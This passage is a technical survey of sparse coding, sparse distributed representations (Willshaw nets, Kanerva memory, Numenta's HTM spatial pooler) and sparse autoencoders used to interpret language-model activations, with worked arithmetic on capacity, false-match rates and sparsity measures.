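# Sparse Coding, Sparse Distributed Representations and Sparse Autoencoders

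## Local, dense and sparse codes

Sparse coding describes each item of data using only a few elements from a large set. For example, it might describe a small patch of a photograph by adding together five or six patterns, most of them short edges, from a set of 200. Graham, in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, credits the neuroscientist Horace Barlow with introducing the idea in 1972. A closely related idea is the sparse distributed representation, a long string of zeros and ones with few ones, in which the whole set of ones carries the meaning. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns sparse codes. Researchers now train sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of large language models to find out which concepts that activity contains.

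The code for an input is the list of values, $a$, that the input gives to a fixed set of $m$ units. A unit can be a neuron, a bit or one entry in a list of numbers. The number of units active at once is $k$. In the simplest case each unit is either on or off, and codes then differ mainly in how many units are on.

In *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, Földiák (2002) calls the fraction of active units, $k/m$, the activity ratio. It is lowest in local codes, where each item has its own unit, as each character has its own key on a computer keyboard (ignoring Shift and Control). In a dense code, about half the units are active for each item, and only their combination identifies it, as in the binary numbers computers use to store characters. In a sparse code, a different small set of units is active for each item. Any code with a ratio above one half is equivalent to one below one half with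 on and off swapped.

### What 40 units can represent

With 40 units, a local code can represent 40 items. A dense code can use every combination of on and off, which makes $2^{40}$, or about $10^{12}$. A sparse code with exactly 4 units on has as many patterns as there are ways to choose 4 things from 40:

$$\binom{40}{4} = \frac{40 \times 39 \times 38 \times 37}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 91{,}390$$

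That is a tiny fraction of the dense total but more than two thousand times the local one. Olshausen's *Things we think we know, and things we should know* gives $m^k$ as a rule of thumb for sparse capacity. For 40 units with four active, this comes to 2.56 million, which is too high by a factor of 28 because it counts the same four units again for each order of choosing them. The rule still shows how fast capacity grows with each extra active unit.

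Most of the capacity of a dense code is useless in practice. Földiák and Endres (2008) estimate in *Sparse coding* that about 40 binary neurons are enough to give every moment of a lifetime its own pattern, and the brain has billions of neurons. So the choice between codes depends on the other benefits of a low activity ratio, not on capacity.

### Reading, interference and generalisation

With a local code, a single downstream unit can always be set up to respond to any chosen set of items and no others. It multiplies each coding unit's value by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total passes a threshold, so it only needs positive weights for the units whose items should trigger a response and zero weights for the rest. Földiák and Endres point out that one trial is enough to learn a response through Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two units whenever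 both are active.

This simple reader cannot compute some functions of a dense code. For example, it cannot respond only when exactly one of two units is on. Each weight alone would have to exceed the threshold, but their sum could not. The threshold also couldn't be negative, or the reader would fire with both units off. No pair of weights meets all these conditions. Such functions need a network with several layers, which Földiák says needs many labelled examples and usually has to be retrained on everything to learn a new association. This objection to dense codes is weaker now, because transformers, the networks behind large language models, learn very well given enough data and energy, although they are not sparse by design, as Graham concedes. The remaining objection is mainly that dense codes are hard to read, both for a single unit and for a person.

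Interference and generalisation both come from shared units. Two random patterns with half of 40 units active share about 10 active units, so whatever a network learns about one item affects its response to nearly every other. Földiák and Endres consider this good for generalisation, though Földiák notes that it often appears as unwanted interference. A local code avoids this interference, but what it learns about one item does not carry over to any other. This is a serious defect in a system with fine discrimination, which may never receive exactly the same input twice. In a sparse code with 4 of 40 units active, two random patterns share 0.4 of an active unit on average. Learning then spreads only between items whose patterns overlap, and a designer or a learning rule can arrange for those items to be similar.

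Several items at once cause a different kind of confusion. Two keys pressed together on a keyboard are still two keys. Two sparse patterns with no unit in common turn on 8 units, and those 8 contain 70 different sets of 4, so 68 further items might seem to be present. Földiák calls these "ghost" items. They do little harm if the code uses only a small share of its 91,390 patterns, since most ghosts then correspond to nothing. Two overlaid dense patterns turn on about 30 units of the 40, which contain some 30 million sets of 20, and there is no hope of telling which two went in. (Sparse patterns also survive noise and the loss of a few units.)

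How sparse a code is doesn't determine what a single active unit means. A code that assigns 4-unit patterns to items at random is exactly as sparse as one whose 4 active units each stand for a property of the item. Földiák regards the meaning of units as a bigger question than sparseness itself. With the random code, one can only check whether a given item is present, while units that stand for properties also show how two items are alike and give a sensible pattern to a new item. Researchers who look for features inside a neural network (properties of the input that the network's activity carries) hope to find a code with meaningful units, which sparseness alone doesn't guarantee.

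### Weighted sums and dictionaries

In most of sparse coding the units take graded values, and the code has to rebuild the input. An input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a patch. Each unit $j$ has a vector $d_j$ of its own, also $n$ numbers long, and the code rebuilds the input by scaling each vector by its unit's value and adding the results:

$$\hat{x} = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m = Da$$

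Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed input, the vectors $d_j$ are the basis vectors, and the dictionary $D$ is the matrix whose $m$ columns are those vectors. The letter $k$ now denotes the number of nonzero units.

For example, a dictionary for inputs of dimension $n = 2$ could have $m = 3$ basis vectors, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The input $(3, 4)$ then has a code with two active units, $(3, 4, 0)$, and a code with only one, $(0, 0, 5)$, because five times $(0.6, 0.8)$ is $(3, 4)$. This dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more basis vectors than input dimensions, which makes it possible to choose the sparser of the two codes.

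The dot product of an input and a basis vector, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, shows how well the vector suits the input. The dot product of $(3, 4)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ is $1.8 + 3.2 = 5$, while the other two basis vectors give 3 and 4. All three basis vectors have length 1, so each dot product measures how far the input extends along that vector. Two vectors with a dot product of zero are at right angles. The basis vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have a dot product of 0.6, so they partly duplicate each other, and a method that uses only dot products will find some of each in the input.

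The input $(4, 3)$ needs two active units in this dictionary, as does any other input off the three basis directions. Graham points out that, in general, a code is sparse only for some set of inputs. In *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) caution that a brain region where few neurons fire is not necessarily doing sparse coding, which they describe as a matter of how efficiently and completely the basis vectors capture the input.

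Work on language models uses the same scheme. The input is an activation vector, the list of values that one layer of the network produces for one token (a word or part of a word). *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation vector may be a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A sparse autoencoder is supposed to learn these vectors as its dictionary entries. Its units are called latents, to distinguish them from the features they are meant to match.

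### Sparse across units or across inputs

"Few active units" can mean that few units are active for each input (population sparseness) or that each unit is active for few inputs (lifetime sparseness). The table below, where 1 means on, shows that a code can have either kind without the other.

| | Input A | Input B | Input C | Input D | Input E | Inputs that turn the unit on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
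| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Unit 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Units on | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | |

Input A turns on only one unit, but that unit is on for every input. Units 2 to 5 are each on only for input E, which turns on the whole population. The averages don't show these differences, because nine of the 25 cells hold a 1 and the average fraction is therefore 0.36 over either rows or columns. Földiák and Endres note that the two averages always agree for on/off units.

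Graded units need a formula, and the same one can serve in both directions. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, a study of models of motion vision, uses

$$s = \frac{1 - \dfrac{(\sum_i r_i)^2}{N \sum_i r_i^2}}{1 - 1/N}$$

where the $r_i$ are $N$ responses. It gives 0 when all the responses are equal and 1 when only one of them is above zero. Run down a column of the table it measures population sparseness, and inputs A to D score 1. Run along a row it measures lifetime sparseness, and unit 1 scores 0.

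A unit that is always on carries no information, and this code cannot distinguish inputs A to D. *Sparse Filtering* (Ngiam, Koh and colleagues) rules out such codes by also requiring high dispersal, meaning that every unit has about the same mean squared activity. If each input activates few units and the activity is spread evenly over the units, each unit must be off for many inputs, so the code also has lifetime sparseness.

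In real brains, different stimuli may activate more of the same neurons than the theory assumes. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, simulated 100 neurons under two conditions, one in which each stimulus activated a different random set and one in which every stimulus activated the same set. Both conditions had the same sparseness score, 1.705. They then measured the average correlation between the responses to different stimuli in recordings from macaque cortex. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.98, but should be about 0 if each stimulus activates a different random set. In contrast, *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports that population and lifetime sparseness are comparable in the primary visual cortex of awake macaques, with about 0.5% of cells responding at half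 their maximum or more to a given natural image. However, comparable averages are weak evidence against correlated responses, since a code in which the same few neurons always fire would also produce them.

Sparse autoencoders can learn both sparse and dense latents. Training keeps the number of active latents per token low, but *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) describes a substantial fraction of latents that fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens. At the other extreme are dead latents, which never fire. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite with known right answers, counts them as wasted capacity.

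### Measures and where they mislead

The activity ratio is the obvious measure for on/off units. For graded units, it depends on the threshold chosen for "on". Because it is an average, it also doesn't reveal units that are always on, like unit 1.

L0 counts the nonzero values in a code. Sparse autoencoder papers report it as the average number of latents that fire per token. A tiny value counts as much as a large one, so $(5, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)$ and $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ both have an L0 of 4. For that reason, Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, call it completely inappropriate for noisy data. L0 is also hard to minimise, because a small change in a nonzero value doesn't change the count, so its gradient there is zero.

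L1, the sum of the absolute values, avoids both problems. It gives 5.03 and 20 for the same two codes, and it falls smoothly as values shrink. But it depends on scale. The codes $(0, 1, 3, 5)$ and $(0, 2, 6, 10)$ have the same shape, but L1 is 9 for one and 18 for the other, so halving every value lowers L1 without making the code sparser. L1 also doesn't measure how concentrated the values are. It is 9 for $(0, 2, 3, 4)$ too, although that total is spread more evenly than in $(0, 1, 3, 5)$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that researchers judge sparse autoencoders by L0 but train them with an L1 penalty. Because L1 depends on scale, the penalty makes the networks systematically underestimate how strongly each feature is present. One remedy is the TopK autoencoder, which drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.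 *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that the remaining values are then trained only to reconstruct the input well.

Kurtosis, the score in the macaque study, measures how far a distribution combines a sharp peak with heavy tails. For a code with mean $\bar{a}$ and standard deviation $s$ it is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{(a_j - \bar{a})^4}{s^4} - 3$$

and the 3 makes a bell curve score zero. Many values near zero and a few large ones push it up. It responds very unevenly, however. For 40 on/off units, going from 20 active to 10 moves kurtosis from −2 to −0.7, and going from 2 active to 1 moves it from 15 to 35. Hurley and Rickard found the same steep rise near the extreme, which makes kurtosis a poor guide for an optimiser starting from a dense code. Földiák and Endres doubt whether it means much for real neurons at all, since researchers had studied it only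 in model neurons that can respond negatively.

Hurley and Rickard tested 15 measures of sparsity against six requirements, among them that rescaling a code should not change its score and that moving weight from a large value to a small one should lower it. L1 met one of the six, L0 two and kurtosis three. Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, met them all. L0 and L1 are still used, L0 because it counts the nonzero values, which is what people care about, and L1 because it is easy to minimise.

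Even when L0 is counted accurately, a lower value is not always better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose features they had chosen. When they set L0 below the average number of active features, the autoencoders mixed features that tended to occur together, and every latent was partly wrong.

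## Sparse distributed representations: binary patterns, overlap and memory

When units can only be on or off, the sparsity of a code is its number of ones, and many questions about the code have exact answers, such as how often two unrelated patterns look alike by chance. This almost never happens when the patterns are long and have few ones, and most of the theory of sparse distributed representations (SDRs) builds on that fact.

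Numenta, a company that models its software on the neocortex (the outer sheet of the mammalian brain), describes a typical SDR in its 2011 white paper *Hierarchical Temporal Memory including HTM Cortical Learning Algorithms*. An input of 20,000 bits may have 5,000 ones at one moment and 9,000 at another, and the system turns either into a pattern of 10,000 units with about 200 active. Each active unit conveys some of the meaning, but it takes the whole set to convey all of it.

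The basic operation on such patterns is to count their overlap, the number of units that are on in both. This equals their dot product. Two patterns match if their overlap reaches a chosen threshold, $\theta$. For example, two 40-unit patterns that each have four units on and share three of them match at $\theta = 3$ but not at $\theta = 4$. Counting the overlap takes time proportional to $k$, the number of active units, however long the patterns are.

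### Willshaw's associative net

Researchers studied sparse binary patterns as a form of memory long before Numenta. In the late 1960s some neurologists liked the hologram as a model of memory, because it spreads each stored item over the whole plate and can recover one item of a pair from the other. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, argued that simpler devices could do better. One was the associative net, which Willshaw (1971) analysed in detail in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*.

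The net is a grid of on/off switches, one wherever an input line crosses an output line. To store a pair of patterns, it activates the $k$ input lines of the first and the $k$ output lines of the second, and turns on every switch where two active lines cross. Switches that are already on stay on. To recall the second pattern, it activates the $k$ input lines again, and each sends a pulse to the output lines through the switches that are on. Every output line in the stored pattern receives $k$ pulses, so an output line fires only if it receives $k$.

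Errors come from switches that other pairs have turned on. Suppose there are $m$ input lines and $m$ output lines. Each stored pair uses $k^2$ of the $m^2$ switches, so after $M$ random pairs the fraction of switches that are on is about

$$p = 1 - e^{-Mk^2/m^2}$$

An output line that should stay silent fires only if all $k$ of its relevant switches happen to be on, which has probability $p^k$. There are about $m$ such lines, so recall is reliable as long as $m\,p^k$ is below 1. The net holds the most information when half the switches are on, and the condition then becomes $k = \log_2 m$. For a million lines that is 20 active lines per pattern. The number of pairs it can store is

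$$M = \frac{m^2}{k^2}\ln 2$$

or about 1.7 billion. With half of the million lines active in every pattern, each pair would turn on a quarter of the switches and the net would fill up after a few dozen pairs.

Part of this gain arises because each sparse pattern carries less information. A pattern with 20 active lines out of a million carries about 340 bits, while a dense one carries a million, and Földiák attributes the larger number of storable pairs to this difference. But the sparse net also uses its switches efficiently. It stores 0.54 bits per switch with a million lines and 0.69 in the limit of a very large net, while an ordinary computer memory could hold 1 bit per switch.

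Willshaw also calculated that the net can still recall accurately if half the switches that should be on fail, or if the cue has only half its active lines. But its patterns then need 84 active lines each, and its capacity falls from 1.7 billion pairs to 39 million.

### When sparseness raises capacity

Sparse patterns help the associative net, but they don't help every network design. Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, studied networks that also link input patterns to output patterns, but through graded connections. They found that whether sparse patterns help depends on how the output units respond and how the connections learn.

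They started with linear output units, whose activity is proportional to their total input, and a plain Hebbian learning rule. Recall is free of interference only if the input patterns are at right angles to each other. Because firing rates cannot be negative, this means that no two patterns can share an active unit. At most $m/k$ patterns meet this condition, where $m$ is the number of inputs and $k$ is the number active in each pattern. Sparseness therefore helps in this case. With 1,000 inputs, the network can store 2 such patterns if 500 inputs are active in each, and 100 if 10 are.

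The advantage disappears if the learning rule subtracts each input's average activity, weakening a connection when the input is less active than usual. Overlapping patterns can be orthogonal after this subtraction. The network can store up to $m$ associations whether the code is sparse or dense.

Output units with a firing threshold can tolerate moderate interference. With these units and the plain Hebbian rule, the number of patterns the network can tell apart grows roughly as $(m/k)^2$, as it does in Willshaw's net. If the rule subtracts the average, the number grows with $m$ and can far exceed it if both the input and output patterns are sparse. Sparseness therefore increases the number of patterns in every case that Rolls and Treves considered except linear units with the subtracting rule.

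However, they counted patterns, and warn that the total retrievable information may depend on sparseness quite differently. The growth also stops before the code is down to one active unit. In Willshaw's net, it stops when $k$ falls below about $\log_2 m$, because false outputs become common. A code with one unit per item would also lose abilities that Rolls and Treves value in distributed patterns, such as completing a partial input and working after some units are lost.

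### Kanerva's memory and Numenta

Pentti Kanerva's 1988 book *Sparse Distributed Memory* describes a memory whose addresses are very long strings of bits. According to Jaeckel's *An Alternative Design for a Sparse Distributed Memory* (1989), it can retrieve data quickly from an address known only approximately. There are $2^{1000}$ addresses of 1,000 bits, far too many to build a location for each, so Kanerva's design has a limited number of "hard locations" at scattered addresses. It writes each item to all the hard locations near the given address and reads by pooling the contents of all those near the address it receives. Retrieval tolerates small errors in the address because a slightly wrong address reaches mostly the same locations.

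Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded Numenta and had earlier hired Kanerva at the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, has pointed out that "sparse" in Kanerva's title refers to the memory, whose stored items are thinly scattered through an enormous space of addresses. The addresses themselves are not sparse. The design does contain something like an SDR, though. *Sparse distributed memory and related models* describes the memory as a neural network whose hidden layer is much larger than its input or output, and only the hidden units near the given address respond. Hawkins took from the book a way of thinking about high-dimensional spaces, above all the idea that randomly chosen points in them almost always have minimal overlap.

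Numenta made this the basis of Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), a model of the neocortex that learns sequences of SDRs and predicts what comes next. *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) gives the underlying mathematics.

### The chance of a false match

Take a stored pattern with $k$ of its $m$ units on, and a second pattern with $k$ units on chosen at random. To share exactly $b$ active units with the stored pattern, the second must have $b$ of its ones among the stored pattern's $k$ active units and the other $k-b$ among the remaining $m-k$. The number of ways to do this is

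$$\binom{k}{b}\binom{m-k}{k-b}$$

For $m = 1024$ and $k = 4$ the counts are as follows.

| Shared active units | Number of patterns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44,836,514,595 |
| 1 | 705,392,560 |
| 2 | 3,118,140 |
| 3 | 4,080 |
| 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45,545,029,376 |

A false match at threshold 2 is any pattern in the rows for 2, 3 or 4. There are 3,122,221 of these, so the chance is 1 in 14,587. In general, the chance that a random pattern reaches the threshold is

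$$P(\text{false match}) = \frac{\sum_{b=\theta}^{k}\binom{k}{b}\binom{m-k}{k-b}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

With a threshold of 2 out of 4, the stored pattern is still recognisable after losing half its active units. A pattern with 20 active units and a threshold of 10 can also lose half of them, but the chance of a false match falls to about 1 in $10^{13}$, because a random pattern must now match on ten units, each with a chance of only about 1 in 50. Raising the threshold to 14 lowers the chance to about 1 in $10^{22}$, but the pattern can then lose only 6 units.

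Length matters as well as sparsity. With $m = 64$ and $k = 4$, a threshold of 2 gives a false match about once in 59 tries. With 32 of the 64 units on and a threshold of 16, the false match rate is 60%, because two random dense patterns share half their active units on average. Ahmad and Hawkins therefore warn against judging SDRs by toy examples. Their more typical setting, $m = 2048$ and $k = 40$, allows $2.37 \times 10^{84}$ patterns, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe ($10^{80}$).

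The same formula gives a bound for many stored patterns, because the chance that a random new pattern matches any of $M$ stored patterns is at most $M$ times the chance that it matches one. For $m = 1024$, $k = 21$ and a threshold of 14, the chance of a false match against a billion stored patterns is less than $10^{-12}$.

### Many patterns in one

A list needs separate storage for each pattern. Merging the patterns into a single one, the union, takes less storage. A unit is on in the union if it is on in any of the stored patterns, and a new pattern counts as a member if all its active units are on in the union. This test never misses a stored pattern, because merging never turns a unit off, but it can accept a pattern that was never stored.

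The chance of that follows from the same kind of reasoning as Willshaw's. One stored pattern leaves a given unit off with probability $1 - k/m$, and $M$ independent patterns all leave it off with probability $(1-k/m)^M$. A random new pattern passes the test if all $k$ of its active units are on in the union, so

$$P(\text{false member}) \approx \left(1-\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right)^{M}\right)^{k}$$

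With $m = 1024$, $k = 20$ and $M = 20$, the probability that a unit is still off is $0.9805^{20}$, or 0.674. About a third of the union is on, and the chance that 20 random units all fall in that third is $0.326^{20}$, about 1 in 5.5 billion. This formula treats the 20 units as independent draws. Ahmad and Hawkins's other formula, which accounts for the units being distinct, gives 1 in 8 billion. With only 2 active units per pattern, the chance of a false match against a union of 20 patterns would be about 1 in 680.

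Storing several SDRs in one array resembles a Bloom filter, a compact way to record which items belong to a set, which Burton Bloom published in 1970. Both methods mark several positions for each item and later check whether all of them are marked. They differ slightly because a Bloom filter may choose the same position twice for one item, while every SDR has exactly $k$ ones.

A union has limited capacity. With $m = 2048$ and $k = 40$, merging 80 patterns leaves only about a fifth of the units off, and the formula gives about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false member. HTM uses unions to hold several predictions at once. If each possible next input would activate 2% of the columns (its name for units of this kind), ten predictions occupy at most 20% of them, and the system can still detect whether the input that arrives was among the ten.

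### Matching on a sample

A detector for a pattern need not look at all its active units. If it checks only a sample of $s$ of them and responds when at least $\theta$ are on, the formula for a false match changes in one place, because the random pattern now has to hit the sample:

$$P(\text{false match}) = \frac{\sum_{b=\theta}^{s}\binom{s}{b}\binom{m-s}{k-b}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

With $m = 1024$, $k = 20$, a sample of 10 and a threshold of 5, the chance of a false match is 1 in 2.5 million. With $m = 2048$, $k = 40$, a sample of 20 and a threshold of 10, it is below 1 in $10^{12}$, although the detector needs only a quarter of the pattern's active bits to match.

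In *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, Ahmad and Hawkins (2016) proposed that real neurons work this way. A pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell of the neocortex, has thousands of synapses along its branches, which are called dendrites. One active synapse far from the cell body has almost no effect, but 8 to 20 active ones close together on a branch set off a local electrical event called an NMDA spike. In the model, each stretch of dendrite is a detector with $s$ synapses and a threshold $\theta$.

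Their main example has 10,000 cells, of which 300 are active, and a dendrite with synapses to 30 of those 300. They give the chance of a false match at a threshold of 12 as about 1 in $10^{12}$. Their formula gives about 1 in 44 billion at 12 and about 1 in $10^{12}$ at 13, so the printed figure may count only overlaps above the threshold. The dendrite also tolerates noise. If 60 of the 300 active cells become inactive, it misses the pattern less than once in $10^7$ times.

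A single stretch of dendrite can also store a union of patterns. If 100 of 20,000 cells are active at a time, the stretch might have 25 synapses for each of ten patterns. Any 15 active synapses would trigger it, even if they belong to different patterns, yet the chance that a random pattern triggers it is still below 1 in $10^{11}$.

Ahmad and Hawkins then looked for thresholds that would keep errors low over a wide range of population sizes, activity levels and synapse counts. They found a range of 9 to 20, close to the measured 8 to 20. The lower end comes from the formula, which puts the median error below 1 in a billion from that threshold. The upper end is weaker evidence, because errors keep falling beyond 20 and the limit rests on a judgement that further improvement would not justify the extra metabolic energy that more synapses need.

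### Patterns that are not random

These error rates all assume random patterns. The single-match formula requires only the new pattern to be random, so the stored pattern can be anything, but the union formula also requires the stored patterns to be independent. Ahmad and Hawkins checked the single-match formula by sampling 100 million random patterns for each setting and found virtually no difference between the formula and the sampled results. Because the samples were random, this confirms the algebra but does not show how well the formula describes real codes.

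Meaningful codes break the assumption by design. If units stand for properties, items with properties in common share active units. Suppose an SDR has 1,024 units with 20 active, and all items of one kind, such as animals, draw their active units from the same 128. Two randomly chosen animals then have an overlap of at least 10 about once in 15,000 tries, compared with once in $10^{13}$ for patterns spread over all the units.

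Uneven use of the units has a similar effect even without such groups. If unit $i$ is on for a fraction $f_i$ of inputs, two independently chosen inputs share $\sum_i f_i^2$ active units on average. For a given average number of active units, this sum is smallest when all the fractions are equal. With 20 active units out of 1,024, the average overlap is 0.39 if all units are used equally and about 1.1 if 100 of them account for half of the activity.

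Some of this extra overlap is useful. A system that generalises may need two animals to match at a low threshold, and such a match should not be called false. The formulas assume that all overlap is due to chance, so they do not distinguish helpful overlap from harmful overlap. Their tiny error rates therefore apply to confusions between unrelated items, while the confusions that matter in practice are more often between similar ones.

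Ahmad and Hawkins acknowledge that their equations assume random, decorrelated activity and that correlation makes overlaps more likely. They reply that learning and inhibition in the cortex tend to decorrelate neurons, though this is disputed (the macaque recordings of Lehky and colleagues suggest strong correlations). They also argue that sparse codes are more robust than they need to be, citing their analysis of noise. But that analysis concerns whether a damaged copy of a pattern still matches the original, not whether two related patterns will be mistaken for each other. They left other distributions to future work. The arithmetic also does not carry over directly to sparse autoencoders, whose codes have graded values and unequal firing rates.

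In 2019 Subutai Ahmad and Luiz Scheinkman of Numenta tested noise tolerance more directly by training ordinary neural networks in which each layer had few active units and few connections. On handwritten digits and spoken commands, these networks were more accurate than dense ones under added noise and about as accurate on clean data. Numenta later pursued such networks largely for their speed, since a computer can skip multiplications by zero.

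### The spatial pooler

HTM converts its inputs into SDRs with a component called the spatial pooler, whose units are called columns. Each column has potential connections to some of the input bits, and each potential connection has a "permanence" between 0 and 1. If the permanence is above a threshold, the connection has a weight of 1. Otherwise, it has no effect. Mnatzaganian, Fokoué and Kudithipudi (2017), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Hierarchical Temporal Memory's Spatial Pooler*, divide the algorithm into three phases.

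In the first phase, overlap, each column counts how many of its working connections lead to input bits that are on, and multiplies the count by its own boost factor. In the second phase, inhibition, the columns with the highest scores in their neighbourhood become active and the rest stay off. This keeps the sparsity of the output fixed regardless of how many input bits are on. In the last phase, learning, an active column raises the permanence of its connections to active input bits and lowers that of the others, so that it will respond more strongly to similar inputs. A column that has been active less often than its neighbours gets a larger boost factor.

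Mnatzaganian and colleagues class this as competitive learning, in which units compete to respond and the winners adjust towards the input. They also call it a form of vector quantisation, which replaces each input with the nearest of a fixed set of prototypes. In the spatial pooler, unlike the simplest version, many columns win at once, and the pattern of winners is the code.

*The HTM Spatial Pooler* is Numenta's own study of how well this works.

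*The HTM Spatial Pooler* (2017) first tests the pooler by repeatedly showing 100 random input patterns to 1,024 columns, of which 2% could be active at once. Before learning, about 30% of the columns responded to none of the inputs, and a few responded to far more than average. After learning, almost every column was active about 2% of the time, and this even use keeps accidental overlap low. After 40 passes through the patterns, changing 40% of an input's active bits no longer changed the output. This is good evidence that the pooler learns to ignore noise in inputs it has seen many times, though unrelated random patterns are the easiest kind to keep apart.

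A more realistic test used the pooler inside a full HTM system that predicted the number of taxi passengers in New York. Predictions were most accurate when the pooler used both learning and boosting. With learning alone, it did about as well as an untrained random pooler, because a large fraction of its columns went unused. The benefit in this task therefore depended on spreading activity evenly across the columns as well as on learning which input bits go together.

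However, boosting can make a pooler forget what it has learned. When the 2017 study switched a trained pooler to a new set of inputs, the pooler adapted quickly but forgot the old set, because boosting brought all the columns into use for the new one. *Improved HTM Spatial Pooler with Homeostatic Plasticity Control* describes a version that turns boosting off once the pooler has reached a stable state, after which the learned SDRs stay the same.

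The spatial pooler is not trained to reconstruct its input from the active columns. *The HTM Spatial Pooler* instead evaluates it on several properties, including how evenly it uses the columns, how well it resists noise and how stable its patterns are over time. Several are needed because each is easy to satisfy alone. A pooler that always activated the same few columns would be perfectly robust to noise but would convey nothing about the input, while one that chose columns at random would use them evenly but give the same input a different pattern each time. The learning rule does not minimise any single quantity that combines these properties.

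As a result, the pooler has no direct measure of what its code leaves out. After training on handwritten digits, some columns responded to a single digit and others to several. This does no harm if the whole set of active columns identifies the input. But if two inputs differ only in a detail that doesn't change which columns win, they get the same SDR, and the learning rule doesn't treat the lost detail as an error.

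## Sparse coding: rebuilding an input from a few basis vectors

Sparse coding, unlike the spatial pooler, directly measures what its code leaves out. It models an input as a weighted sum of basis vectors, $x \approx Da$, and the code for $x$ is the list $a$ that minimises

$$E(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Da\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$$

The difference $x - Da$ is the residual, the part of the input that the code does not reconstruct, and $\|x - Da\|^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. The factor of one half only simplifies the algebra. The second term is the L1 norm of the code multiplied by a positive number $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. The dictionary $D$ is known here, and learning it from data is a separate problem.

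Consider the three-vector dictionary from earlier, with $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The input $(1.2, 1.6)$ equals both $2d_3$ and $1.2d_1 + 1.6d_2$, and infinitely many mixtures of these two codes also reconstruct it exactly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, four candidate codes compare as follows.

| Code | Active units (L0) | L1 | Error term | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 2 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.280 |
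| (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 3 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.240 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| (0, 0, 1.9) | 1 | 1.9 | 0.005 | 0.195 |

Three of the codes rebuild the input perfectly, so their $E$ differs only in the L1 penalty. Of these, the code that uses only $d_3$ has the lowest L1 and the lowest L0. The code $(0, 0, 1.9)$ adds 0.005 of error but reduces the penalty by 0.01, and no other code has a lower $E$.

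### How the L1 penalty produces zeros

Suppose that only one unit is available, and that its basis vector has length 1 and a dot product of $b$ with the input. Apart from a constant, $E$ is then $\frac{1}{2}(b - a)^2 + \lambda|a|$, and the value of $a$ that minimises it is

$$S_\lambda(b) = \operatorname{sign}(b)\,\max(|b| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

This function, soft thresholding, moves a value towards zero by $\lambda$, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is less than $\lambda$. With $b = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ it gives 1.9.

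The zeros come from the shape of the L1 penalty, which falls by the same amount for each small decrease in $a$, however close $a$ is to zero. The squared error hardly changes near its minimum, then rises faster as $a$ moves further away. For a unit with a small $b$, the penalty falls by more than the error rises all the way down to $a = 0$, so the unit switches off. A squared penalty, $a^2$, makes values small but leaves them all active, because its slope flattens out near zero.

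The penalty also makes the surviving values too low, and small values lose the largest fraction. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a value that should be 2 loses 5%, while one that should be 0.15 loses two thirds. A researcher can correct this by keeping the same active units and recomputing their values by least squares, without the penalty. In the example, this changes 1.9 back to 2.

The L1 penalty also depends on the lengths of the basis vectors. If $d_1$ were ten times as long, its unit would need only a tenth of the value to make the same contribution, so the penalty would favour $d_1$ just because it is longer. Sparse coding therefore normally uses basis vectors of length 1.

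### The most probable code

Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, derive the same objective from assumptions about how inputs arise. They assume that an input is a weighted sum of basis vectors plus Gaussian noise, the random error that follows a bell curve. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the probability of seeing $x$ when the code is $a$ is proportional to

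$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - Da\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

They also assume that the units are independent and that each unit's value $a_j$ follows a Laplacian distribution, with probability proportional to $\exp(-\theta|a_j|)$. This distribution has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a bell curve, so a unit is usually near zero and occasionally large. Multiplying over all the units gives a joint probability proportional to $\exp(-\theta\|a\|_1)$.

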